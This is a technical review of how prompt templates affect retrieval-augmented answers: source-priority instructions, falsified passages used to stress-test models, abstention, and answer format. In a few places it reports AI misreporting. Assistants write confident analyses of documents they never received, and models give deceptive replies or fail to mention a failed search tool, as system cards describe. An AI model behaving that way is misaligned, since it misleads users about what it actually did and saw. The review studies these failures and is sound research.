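*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen systems on trivia questions with two versions of a source-priority instruction. The systems were seven large models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, four small open models, and four search agents, which are models trained to look things up. The researchers turned off live search so that every system received the same text.

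For each question, the researchers took a passage that supported the right answer and changed one assertion so that it supported a wrong one. In their example, the changed passage says an institute was founded in Southbridge instead of Northbridge. The strict and soft prompts differ only in their instruction about the documents. The strict one tells the model to treat them as "the primary source of truth" and to answer even if they seem mistaken. The soft one allows the model to use them but tells it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

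The main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = answers that match the false claim and not the true answer ÷ questions the model answered correctly closed-book

The formula leaves out questions that the model got wrong without a passage, so it counts only cases in which the edited passage could have led the model to change a correct answer. For example, Llama 3 8B answered one question with "Tomb Raider" when it had no documents. Given a passage edited to support "Uncharted", it kept "Tomb Raider" under the soft instruction and switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

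The strict instruction raised the misleading rate for every system, on every dataset and wherever the false claim appeared in the passage. When the claim was near the beginning, GPT-5.6's rate on TriviaQA was 20.4% under the strict instruction and 7.9% under the soft one. The average increase across all fifteen systems was 11.8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 13.5 on HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one document) and 10.9 on SearchQA. The table gives TriviaQA results for five of the systems, averaged over the three positions.

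| System | Misled, strict (%) | Misled, soft (%) | Correct with unedited passage, strict (%) | Correct with unedited passage, soft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3 | 7.5 | 92.8 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 26.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Search-R1 (search agent) | 49.6 | 41.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

The strict instruction helped very little when the passage was correct. With unedited passages, accuracy rose for some systems and fell for others, and the average changed by less than one point on each dataset.

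In a separate test with 500 questions and two small models, Zhou, Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between strict and soft instructions when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, the case where a strict instruction might be expected to help most. On questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly closed-book, it answered correctly with an accurate passage 72.4% of the time under the soft instruction and 70.4% under the strict one. Qwen3-8B scored 72.9% and 73.0%. Both differences could be due to chance. These models apparently used the passage just as well under the soft instruction, perhaps because a model that can't produce the right answer from memory is unlikely to reject the one in the passage.

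The exact wording seems to matter less than the rule it expresses. Zhou, Chen and colleagues rewrote both the strict and the soft instruction twice and tested them on two models with 300 questions. The gap between the two instructions was 10.8 to 11.6 points for one model and 7.8 to 9.3 for the other. It also appeared on medical exam questions in English and Chinese, averaging between 12 and 13 points for the large models. The search agents often followed false claims even under the soft instruction, possibly because their training had rewarded them for using what they found.

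The misleading rates are surprisingly low. In Jeripity Venkata's trivia test, models told to use only the document followed a false sentence essentially every time, but GPT-5.6 did so for about a fifth of the questions here. "Primary source" is a weaker demand than "only", and the model could answer all of these questions without the passages. The other passages in the prompt may also have supported the true answer. In the 500-question check, where the other passages contained neither answer, Llama 3 8B had a misleading rate of 64.5% under the strict instruction, compared with 38.3% in the main test. But that check used different questions and a compressed version of the model, so the other passages may not explain the difference.

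A "misled" answer is also faithful, since it repeats the passage. The misleading rate is a fair measure of harm for trivia, where the truth does not depend on the document, but it would be a poor one for the shop's refund period, which the policy itself sets at 45 days. A soft instruction might protect customers from a mistake about consumer law in the policy, but it could also lead the model to answer "30 days" instead.

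### Asking the model to check the passage

Many templates ask the model to check the passage before using it. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found that such a template can make models more susceptible to false information. They used questions about news events, each with a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer, all written by Gemini 3 Flash.

The baseline template tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believes if the two disagree. The checking template, called Verify, has the model judge whether the passage is "sufficient and trustworthy", then answer from it or abstain. The table shows the results for 1,827 questions about events before the models' training data ended.

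| Model | False answer from false passage, baseline (%) | False answer from false passage, Verify (%) | Correct with true passage, baseline (%) | Correct with true passage, Verify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

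The steps in Verify explain much of the rise in false answers. They direct the model to check whether the passage is relevant, consistent with itself and detailed enough to answer the question. A well-written false passage meets all three conditions. No step directs the model to compare the passage with what it learned in training, which is the one check that could have exposed the error.

Accuracy with true passages fell mostly because of abstentions. One question asked which caucus two members of the US Congress tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini accepted a false passage that named the "Freedom First Caucus", but abstained when a true passage named the America First Caucus. Under the baseline template, it answered correctly with both passages.

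The passages themselves may have partly caused this pattern. A model knows little about events after its training data ended, so equally clear true and false passages should persuade it about equally. But under Verify, GPT-5.1 gave the false passage's answer 91.2% of the time and the true passage's answer 78.0% of the time. The false passages may have stated their answers more directly. Gemini also judged the replies, and no people checked them.

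Lai and Huang then tried to separate the effect of checking from the effect of giving the passage priority. On 902 questions about recent events, they tested an additional template that gives the passage priority without asking for a check. This template raised the rate of false answers above the baseline in all five models, from 82.3% to 97.3% for o4-mini. Verify, which combines priority with a check, had lower rates than priority alone, by between about 2 points for o4-mini and 17.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. So checking probably helps a little, but in some models the priority rule raises the rate by more than checking lowers it. The templates also differ in other wording, which could account for some of these differences.

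A more direct warning that the passage may be misleading, with an instruction to prioritize the model's own knowledge, worked better for facts the models knew. Under Verify, GPT-5.1 had switched from a correct answer to a false one on 552 questions. With the warning, it answered 546 of these correctly. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline for all five models. On recent events, however, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time with the warning, since it had little knowledge of its own to rely on.

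### Presenting the passage as someone's opinion

Another way to keep a model to the passage is to change the question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, turned the passage into a statement by a narrator called Bob and asked for Bob's opinion. Their template has this form:

Bob said, "{passage}" Q: {question} in Bob's opinion? A:

For the refund policy, the prompt would quote Bob as saying that customers have 45 days and then ask how long they have in Bob's opinion. A model can answer an ordinary factual question from memory, but its memory contains nothing about Bob's views. The wording also lets the model report the claim without endorsing it, because "45 days" is what Bob said even if he is wrong.

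The researchers tested this on passages with swapped names. They used the memorization ratio described earlier, which falls as a model follows the passage more often. The table gives their results on reading-comprehension questions for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of that period.

| Template | No examples in prompt (%) | With examples that contain false facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2 | 7.0 |
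| Question ends "based on the given text" | 16.6 | 4.9 |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0 | 3.9 |
| Bob's opinion plus an instruction | 9.1 | 3.0 |

The fall from 35.2% to 3.0% that the paper highlights combines three changes, and the examples accounted for most of it. These were passages with altered facts, each followed by the passage's answer, and they reduced the ratio to 7.0% even with the plainest template. Examples with true facts raised the ratio to 53.3%, perhaps because the model could have answered them from memory.

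Without examples, the opinion wording still cut the ratio by more than two thirds. But just ending the question with "based on the given text" achieved about three quarters of that reduction, bringing the ratio down to 16.6%. When the passage was true, the opinion wording lowered accuracy only slightly, with the right answer appearing in 91.3% of replies, compared with 92.1% for the basic template.

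Results on newer models are mixed and come from a different task. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, gave sixteen open models five documents per question. The models had to answer, refuse if the documents were insufficient, or report that the documents contradicted each other. Qwen3-4B made the right choice 80% of the time with an opinion prompt and an added instruction, compared with 59% with a prompt that simply restricted it to the documents. But gpt-oss-20b scored 61% with the opinion prompt and 80% with the restrictive one, and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 54% and 64%. With either prompt, most of the other models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

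*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) also includes an opinion-based prompt in its tests of chatbots for government policies. It removes the fact needed to answer each question, so the tests measure whether a model abstains, not whether it will override its memory.

The opinion wording probably helps less now. Current models in Jeripity Venkata's test already followed the document when given a plain instruction to use only that text, which leaves little room for improvement on short, clear passages. Customers may also find the mention of Bob strange. The wording could still help when a model keeps answering from memory, but a developer would have to test it against a plain instruction first.

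### The form of the answer

Changing the instruction about how to write the answer can affect the faithfulness score as much as changing the search system. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared two answer templates on the same questions. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and also judged what share of their claims the retrieved text supported.

With the first template, the model was told to answer in one concise sentence based only on the context, with no explanation, and the average score was 0.613. With the second, it was told to cite the supporting passage for each claim and to say so if the context was insufficient. The score was 0.774, which is 0.161 higher. With two more elaborate search systems, the differences were 0.175 and 0.173.

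The templates differ in length, in their citation requirements and in whether they invite the model to say when information is missing, so this comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered. Levy and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment with 50 questions, in which they kept the retrieved text the same and varied only the guidance on length.

| Guidance on length | Average length (tokens) | Supported share of claims |
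|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 |
| None | 62 | 0.862 |
| In detail, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 |

Asking for detail lowered the score considerably, so greater length seems unlikely to explain why the citing template did better. The citations or the permission to admit a gap are more likely causes. A model that has to cite a passage for each claim may leave out claims for which it can't find one.

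In the paper, a statistical adjustment for answer length reduced the citing template's lead from 0.161 to 0.109. The citing template produces longer answers, so if longer answers generally score lower, the adjustment should have increased its lead. Length may have had a different effect in the two experiments, which used different questions.

Differences between templates can also make one system look better than another. Levy and colleagues report a score of 0.739 for a simple search system and 0.911 for one that checks and revises its work over several rounds. The simple system used the one-sentence template, and the revising system used the citing template. When both systems used the same template, the revising system led by only 0.047 with the one-sentence version and 0.061 with the citing version, so most of its apparent advantage may come from the template. Levy and colleagues warn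 readers not to compare scores across the two templates.

None of these scores includes coverage, so the experiment on length doesn't show how many relevant facts a developer would lose by asking for short answers.

### Where to put the question and how to mark the passage

Some templates put the question before the passage and others put it after, and there are plausible reasons for each. Attention heads use only earlier tokens, so a question placed first can influence how the model processes the passage. If the question comes last, the model can use the whole passage while it processes the question, and the question is close to the start of the answer.

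Many recent experiments, including *RAG-Stress* and *FutureBench*, put the question before the passage. The template in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses the same order. It also marks the passage with tags and includes an instruction to put the reasoning and final answer in separate tags. The results of these experiments may not apply exactly to a template that puts the passage first.

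Huq and colleagues compared six templates, but they measured something narrower than faithfulness. They trained a small classifier to read a model's internal vectors at the last token of the prompt. From these, it predicted whether the documents contained an answer, lacked one or contradicted each other. They then trained the classifier on one template and tested it on the others:

- Paraphrasing the instruction, replacing the label "Document" with "Passage", or removing the instruction entirely made little difference.
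- Moving the question in front of the documents lowered the classifier's accuracy.
- Putting the documents, question and answer in tags mainly affected some of the smaller models.

The classifier worked less well when the question came first, a layout it was not trained on, but the model's answers could be just as good. The model may store the same information in a different form when the order changes. Removing the instruction had a small effect, perhaps because a model can detect that the answer is missing without being asked to. The instruction can still affect what the model does next.

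A fair test of order would use the same passages, questions and instructions throughout, change only the position of the question, and score the answers. Tags need the same kind of test, though they are still a practical way to separate a document from the rest of the prompt when it contains its own headings, questions or instructions.

### Where the answer is and how much text surrounds it

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), now a standard reference on the use of long prompts, Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models several documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or end of the prompt and worst when it was in the middle. Those models are now very old, so the result is a reason to test whether current ones behave the same way.

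Zhou, Chen and colleagues studied position on a much smaller scale by moving the answer sentence within its passage. On average, false claims were most persuasive at the end of the passage. The average misleading rates for the fifteen systems under the strict instruction were as follows.

| Dataset | Beginning (%) | Middle (%) | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| HotpotQA | 35.8 | 32.8 | 41.3 |
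| SearchQA | 29.3 | 26.9 | 35.0 |

A closer check with two models and 300 questions supports the advantage of the end under the strict instruction, with a rate about 10 points higher at the end than in the middle. It found no clear difference between the beginning and the middle, or between any positions under the soft instruction. In the main test, some systems showed no advantage for the end. For example, GPT-5.6's rates on TriviaQA under the strict instruction were 20.4% at the beginning, 20.7% in the middle and 19.9% at the end.

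Position made little difference when the passage was true. Under the strict instruction, average accuracy on TriviaQA was about 85% with the answer at the beginning or in the middle and 86% with it at the end. So the models could find the answer in all three places, and position mainly affected whether they followed a false claim instead of their memory. The documents came after the question in this template, so the last one ended very close to where the model began its answer. That could explain the effect of position on false claims, and putting the question last might weaken it.

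Huq and colleagues increased the number of documents in the prompt from five to twenty and, for each size, trained a new classifier to detect from the model's vectors whether it had enough evidence. The classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 82.1% with Qwen3-4B and from 83.8% to 71.7% with Llama 3.2 3B, so adding documents apparently made this harder to detect in these small models. The drop may be smaller in large models. Huq and colleagues again did not score the models' answers.

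Levy and colleagues expanded the collection that their systems searched from about 5,000 documents to 200,000. In the three more capable systems, faithfulness peaked at around 50,000 documents, dipped at 100,000 and then recovered. The search system still selected only a small part of the collection for each prompt, so this result gives little reason to think that a model could handle far more text at once.

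Vectara's leaderboard is still the more relevant evidence on long passages, because error rates there rose with the length and complexity of the article. But long articles also tend to be more technical, and they contain more that a summary could get wrong. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could ask the same question about a short passage before and after surrounding it with true but irrelevant text. It would be sensible for a shop to put only the refund section of its handbook in the prompt, provided that the search system reliably finds that section.

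### One template in two versions

Suppose the shop puts its policy in tags, follows it with the customer's question, and is choosing between two sets of instructions:

- **Version A:** "Answer from the policy, even if it seems mistaken. Name the sentence that supports each claim. If the policy does not give the answer, say so."
- **Version B:** "Use the policy where it helps, but go by your own knowledge if the two disagree. Answer in detail."

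The experiments suggest these differences:

| Situation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The policy correctly gives 45 days | 45 days | Usually 45 days, with some risk of 30 |
| The policy wrongly says that EU law gives online buyers 7 days to cancel (the usual period is 14) | More likely to repeat 7 days | More likely to correct it to 14 |
| The customer asks a broad question about returns | Fewer unsupported details | More unsupported details |

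Version B should usually get the refund period right because the model is unlikely to know this shop's terms. Models also knew little about the recent news events in *FutureBench*, and with a soft instruction, four of five still followed even false passages more than 90% of the time. The fifth, o4-mini, did so 69% of the time. The risk of "30 days" is harder to judge because these experiments also tested specific facts rather than general norms.

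The prediction about EU law has stronger evidence, since all fifteen systems in *RAG-Stress* were more likely to repeat a false claim under the strict instruction. But the difference may be modest, and many answers would probably be the same under both versions. The prediction about unsupported details relies on two experiments by Levy and colleagues, both with GPT-5.1.

The shop could also tell the model to follow the policy on the shop's own terms but point out any statement about the law that looks wrong. This would suit the shop better than either version, but the model would have to tell the two kinds of statement apart. The shop would need to test this on real questions, including some with deliberate mistakes in the policy, and change one instruction at a time. Versions A and B differ both in which source takes priority and in answer format, so comparing their scores would not show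 which change caused any difference.

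## When the passage does not contain the answer

Many templates, including the shop's, contain an instruction to abstain when the passage does not give the answer. This instruction works almost perfectly in some tests, but in others models still answer a large share of the questions they should decline.

### What makes a passage sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a passage sufficient for a question if at least one answer is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a location for a question about someone's birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true. A policy that misprints the refund deadline is still sufficient for a question about the deadline.

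Some questions need several facts. A passage stating only that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. It would if it also stated that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The model may combine facts from the passage but may not supply a missing fact.

Ambiguous cases are harder to classify. A question might ask what sport Mia plays when the passage mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this passage as sufficient because it gives an answer for each Mia and a way to tell them apart. But "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would make the passage sufficient.

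The judge models described earlier check whether the passage supports a given answer. Sufficiency depends only on the question and the passage, so a program can test for it before the model replies, even if nobody knows the right answer. The two tests can also give different results. For example, a passage about a different person with the same name may be sufficient for the question without supporting the answer in the answer key.

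To automate the test, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 question-passage pairs. A model that checks whether the passage supports the known right answer agreed on only 83%, mainly because it missed passages that people had labelled sufficient.

### What models do when the passage falls short

Joren and colleagues then used this automatic rater on three sets of test questions. For Musique, whose questions require two to four facts, 55.4% of the passages were insufficient, and the share was similar for HotpotQA. Even for FreshQA, where people had chosen web pages to support each answer, 22.6% were insufficient. Many wrong answers on such tests may therefore be due to insufficient passages rather than to how the model read them.

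Models abstained less often when they were given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Claude's 52% conflicts with other results in the paper, which imply that it answered about half or more of the questions correctly on every dataset. A lower abstention rate can be appropriate, because many of the passages contained the answer.

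The 115 hand-labelled pairs are more informative because they separate the two kinds of passage. The first three columns of figures below cover the 52 pairs with an insufficient passage.

| Model | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Wrong with a sufficient passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 25.4 |
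| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 14.3 |

Claude almost never answered wrongly when the passage was sufficient, but it did so on more than a third of the pairs with an insufficient passage. All five models abstained more often than they answered wrongly on these pairs. On Musique, however, wrong answers were more common than abstentions.

Whether a poor passage is worse than none depends on what the model would have done without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro made no closed-book errors on FreshQA because it declined every question, so any passage could only add errors. Mistral 7B, a small open model, often guessed, and 63.6% of its closed-book answers on Musique were wrong. When it was given passages, some with the answer and some without, its error rate fell slightly to 59.4%. Its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, and its correct answers rose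 from 6.6% to 28.8%.

Newer models have improved unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, says that GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the AbstentionBench questions it should have declined to answer, compared with 44% for the older o3. Some of these questions lack necessary information, while others are vague or badly posed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for more details in health conversations much less often than GPT-5.2 did, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing.

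### Correct answers from insufficient passages

Making the model abstain whenever the passage is insufficient would also remove correct answers. Joren and colleagues report that the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the rater had found the passage insufficient.

Memory probably explains most of this, and luck explains some, since a guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the model combines a fact from the passage with one from memory. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that learned about the series in training can work out the answer. This helps explain why models still got many questions right after the researchers excluded those the model could answer closed-book.

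The rater's mistakes may also inflate the figure. On the hand-labelled pairs, models were right in only 8% to 23% of cases where the passage was insufficient, although the researchers had deliberately made that set difficult.

Forcing a model to abstain when the passage is insufficient can lose many correct answers. GPT-4o was right on 61.4% of the Musique questions with an insufficient passage. If it had declined all of them, it would have lost about 34 correct answers per 100 Musique questions (0.554 × 0.614) and avoided at most 21 wrong ones.

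That would be a bad tradeoff for a quiz app, but the shop already chose to give up such answers when it wrote a template that restricts the model to the policy.

### Telling the model to abstain

In a small test, a plain instruction to abstain stopped nearly all unwanted answers. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. Ten came with a passage that contained the answer, and the other 40 came with a passage that lacked it, no passage, contradictory sources or a demand for a confident reply. The instruction cut the error rate from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

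The instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each decline one of the ten answerable questions. That is a rate of 10%, but with only ten questions the true rate could be close to zero or above 40%.

Hintsanen also tried an external gate, a program that blocks an answer if the model seems to have too little support for it. The gate checks whether the model gives the same answer three times, keeps it when the question is reworded, and uses words from the passage. It blocked no answers to the answerable questions. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through seven of GPT-4o's ten answers, because the model had consistently chosen one side.

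With both methods together, error rates were 0% to 4%. The instruction alone brought the rate to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the gate added nothing for them on these questions, but it was more useful for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a separate test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no passage and counted every answer as an error, even a true one. Without the instruction, none of the models abstained. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. With the gate added, it abstained on all 100.

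The same kind of instruction did much worse in a more realistic test. Foo and colleagues built the test from questions and answers about government policies in Singapore, such as pensions and immigration. For each question, they removed the entry with the answer and gave GPT-4o some of the remaining entries. The basic prompt told the model to cite its sources and to say if it found nothing relevant. The strict prompt told it to rely only on the text provided and to abstain if the information was missing. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

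| Prompt | Text provided | Abstained (%) | Answered mostly wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8 | 75 |
| Basic | Five closest entries | 40.2 | 42 |
| Narrator's opinion | Five closest entries | 38.4 | 46 |
| Strict | All remaining entries | 49.2 | 38 |
| Strict | Five closest entries | 60.7 | 26 |

The strict wording helped, but the model still gave a mostly wrong answer to about a quarter of the questions. This is far worse than GPT-4o's result in Hintsanen's test, perhaps because the remaining entries covered the same policies and looked as though they might contain the answer. The model may also have sometimes detected internally that the answer was missing and given one anyway, as Nguyen and colleagues found that models sometimes do.

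Adding text made GPT-4o abstain more often in this test but less often in Joren and colleagues' test, so passages do not always make a model more willing to answer. Without any text, GPT-4o abstained on 1.8% of questions in this test, compared with 34.4% in theirs. An instruction to report finding nothing relevant may also have little effect when there is no text to search.

A model may not abstain even when given an explicit option to do so. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time, GPT-5 19.2% and Llama 3 8B 15.6%.

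These figures are weak evidence about reference passages, because the researchers removed an answer option but no information. A patient's symptoms may still point clearly to a diagnosis that is no longer listed. A model that recognises this has good reason to think the information is sufficient and the options are wrong, but it could not choose "none of the above". GPT-5 answered 83% of the original questions correctly, so it may often have been in this position.

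### When the slot is empty

Sometimes the passage never reaches the prompt. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to the model Claude, lists several causes, including failed uploads, scanned pages with no readable text and links that lead to a login page. If the program doesn't detect the failure, it sends the rest of the template anyway, so the model receives, for example, an instruction to summarise a contract without the contract itself.

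OpenAI tested a similar failure with images. It took questions about charts, removed the charts, and measured how often a model answered anyway. The GPT-5 system card reports rates of 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task, so the test resembled its training.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports separate results for prompts with strict and lenient output rules. When the image was missing, GPT-5.1 still answered about 34% of the time under both. GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the time under lenient rules and 88.8% under strict ones, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI explains that the model prioritized the output rule over abstaining. This explains the gap between GPT-5.2's two rates, but not why it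 did worse than GPT-5.1 even under lenient rules.

The result matters for any template with a rigid output format. If the only permitted output is a number, a model cannot follow the format and also report that the image is missing. A developer could allow one more output, such as "NO IMAGE", though OpenAI's published results do not include a test of this.

Models are better at admitting that a search tool has failed than that an image is missing. One likely reason is that an error message is text the model can read, while a missing image may leave no trace in the prompt. When every call to the search tool returned an error, o3 gave a deceptive reply 61% of the time, GPT-5 11% and GPT-5.2 about 9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6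 Astra.

The program that fills the template can check whether the slot is empty before it sends the prompt, so the developer does not have to rely on the model to handle this case. If the slot is empty, the program can either stop or insert a line such as "The document could not be loaded." Garbled or cut-off text is harder to detect this way.

### Choosing which answers to show

Selective generation lets the model answer and then uses a separate program to decide whether to show the answer or abstain. Showing fewer answers should raise their accuracy:

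accuracy of answers given = correct answers ÷ answers given

The simplest rule is to withhold the answer whenever the passage is insufficient. The table, calculated from Joren and colleagues' results, shows what this rule would have done on the 115 hand-labelled pairs. The calculation uses the human labels, so an automatic rater would do somewhat worse.

| Model | Answers given, no rule | Accuracy (%) | Answers given, with rule | Accuracy (%) |
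|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 74 | 56 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 66 | 62 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 60 | 87 |

For Claude, the rule removes 19 wrong answers and 5 correct ones. For GPT-4o, it removes 8 wrong answers and 12 correct ones, so the rule makes sense there only if a wrong answer does considerably more harm than a correct one does good.

Joren and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct. The program abstained when the resulting score fell below an adjustable threshold. For the same number of answers, this method was often more accurate than using the model's estimate alone. The gain was over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when the program showed only the highest-scoring answers, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it showed about 70% of its answers. The sufficiency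 label did not help Gemma on Musique, because the model got so few questions right.

One experiment trained Mistral to say "I don't know" by using that reply in a fifth of its training examples. After training, it abstained on about 2% of Musique questions at most, compared with 11.8% before, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. Other training can work much better. On SimpleQA without web search, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and got 24% of those answers right. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered only 48% but got 46% of those right, so it gave almost as many correct answers with about a third of the errors.

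The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, showing an answer with probability p of being correct is worthwhile when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong refund promise does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the shop should show only answers with more than an 80% chance of being right.

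This calculation requires a reliable estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence may not provide one. In the clinical test with the correct option removed, an 80% threshold on stated confidence would still have let through wrong answers from GPT-5 on 18.6% of the questions and from GPT-4o on 42.8%. A separate check of the passage does not depend on the model's confidence, which is probably why combining the two works better.

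## When the passage is false or about something else

In May 2024, AI-written answers in a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Both answers were faithful to their sources. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) traces the glue advice to a joke in a forum thread and the rock advice to a satirical article.

A faithful answer can go wrong in three ways. The passage may be false, as when a typing error turns the shop's 45-day refund period into 54 days. It may be true but cover a different year, place or person, as when it gives the refund terms of the shop's branch in another country. Or the prompt may contain passages that contradict each other, so no single answer can agree with all of them.

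### True passages about another year, place or person

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared false passages with out-of-scope ones on the same questions. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages. In one question, the options for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997 are $5.15, $13.50, $4.25, $5.85 and "Insufficient information".

| Passage | What it states | Answer it supports |
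|---|---|---|
| Right | The wage on 1 January 1997 was $4.25 | $4.25 |
| False | The wage on 1 January 1997 was $5.15 | $5.15 |
| Out of scope | The wage on 1 January 1998 was $5.15 | $5.15 |

The false and out-of-scope passages for a given question always support the same wrong answer, so a difference in results can't come from one wrong answer being more tempting than the other. Other questions are about who held an office on a given date, or about things that share a name, such as two places in Ohio called Adams Township.

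Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered every question with no passage, with each passage alone, and with the right passage next to each misleading one, in both orders. The prompt had no instruction on how to use the passages. The table covers only the questions that each model answered correctly with no passage, between 388 and 512 per model. "Misled" means the model switched to the wrong answer that the misleading passage supports.

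| Passages in the prompt | Correct (%) | Misled (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope alone | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| False alone | 17.9 | 75.4 | 6.4 |
| Right, then out of scope | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Out of scope, then right | 98.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Right, then false | 95.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| False, then right | 58.9 | 38.1 | 2.7 |

Adding the right passage cut errors from out-of-scope passages to 0.9% on average across the two orders, but errors from false passages fell only to 21.0%. This difference makes sense. With an out-of-scope passage, the wages for 1997 and 1998 can both be true, and the model only has to match the date. The right and false passages give different wages for the same date, so the model can't use the date to choose between them. Although the model's memory agreed with the right passage, it chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage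 came first.

The effect of order may not carry over to other templates. Wang and colleagues put the question before the passages, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and they could not tell which of the two caused the effect. Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that false claims were most persuasive at the end of a passage, though they moved a sentence within one passage instead of swapping two passages. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a test of six open models on biomedical questions, also reports that reversing the order of a correct and a contradictory document changed the models' answers and their confidence. A developer who can't control which passage comes first should test both orders.

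The 29.3% average for out-of-scope passages depends heavily on one model. OLMo 2 13B was misled 72.8% of the time, while the other five averaged 20.6%. The rate also varied by type of question: out-of-scope passages misled the models on 73.6% of questions about things that share a name, but on only 7.6% of a set of questions about facts that vary by location.

Some of the closed-book answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. To check this, Wang and colleagues put the answer options of 200 questions in three different orders. Only 62% of the answers that were correct in the original order were correct in all three. On the questions that models answered correctly in all three orders, out-of-scope passages misled them 17.6% of the time and false ones 57.9%. These lower figures are probably closer to the rates for facts a model really knows.

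### Telling a model to ignore passages that do not apply

When Wang and colleagues asked the models separately whether each passage applied to the question, the models correctly rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope ones. On average, models were still misled on 20.3% of the questions where they had judged the out-of-scope passage inapplicable, compared with 66.1% where they had judged it applicable. OLMo again raised the 20.3% average, with a rate of 62%, compared with 7% to 19% for the others.

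Wang and colleagues then added an instruction for the models to use only evidence that "applies to the exact entity, time, population, and conditions asked about", not to correct the evidence from their own knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory. The table shows results without and with this instruction. The first row covers all 959 questions.

| Passages | Correct, without → with (%) | Misled, without → with (%) | Abstained, without → with (%) |
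|---|---|---|---|
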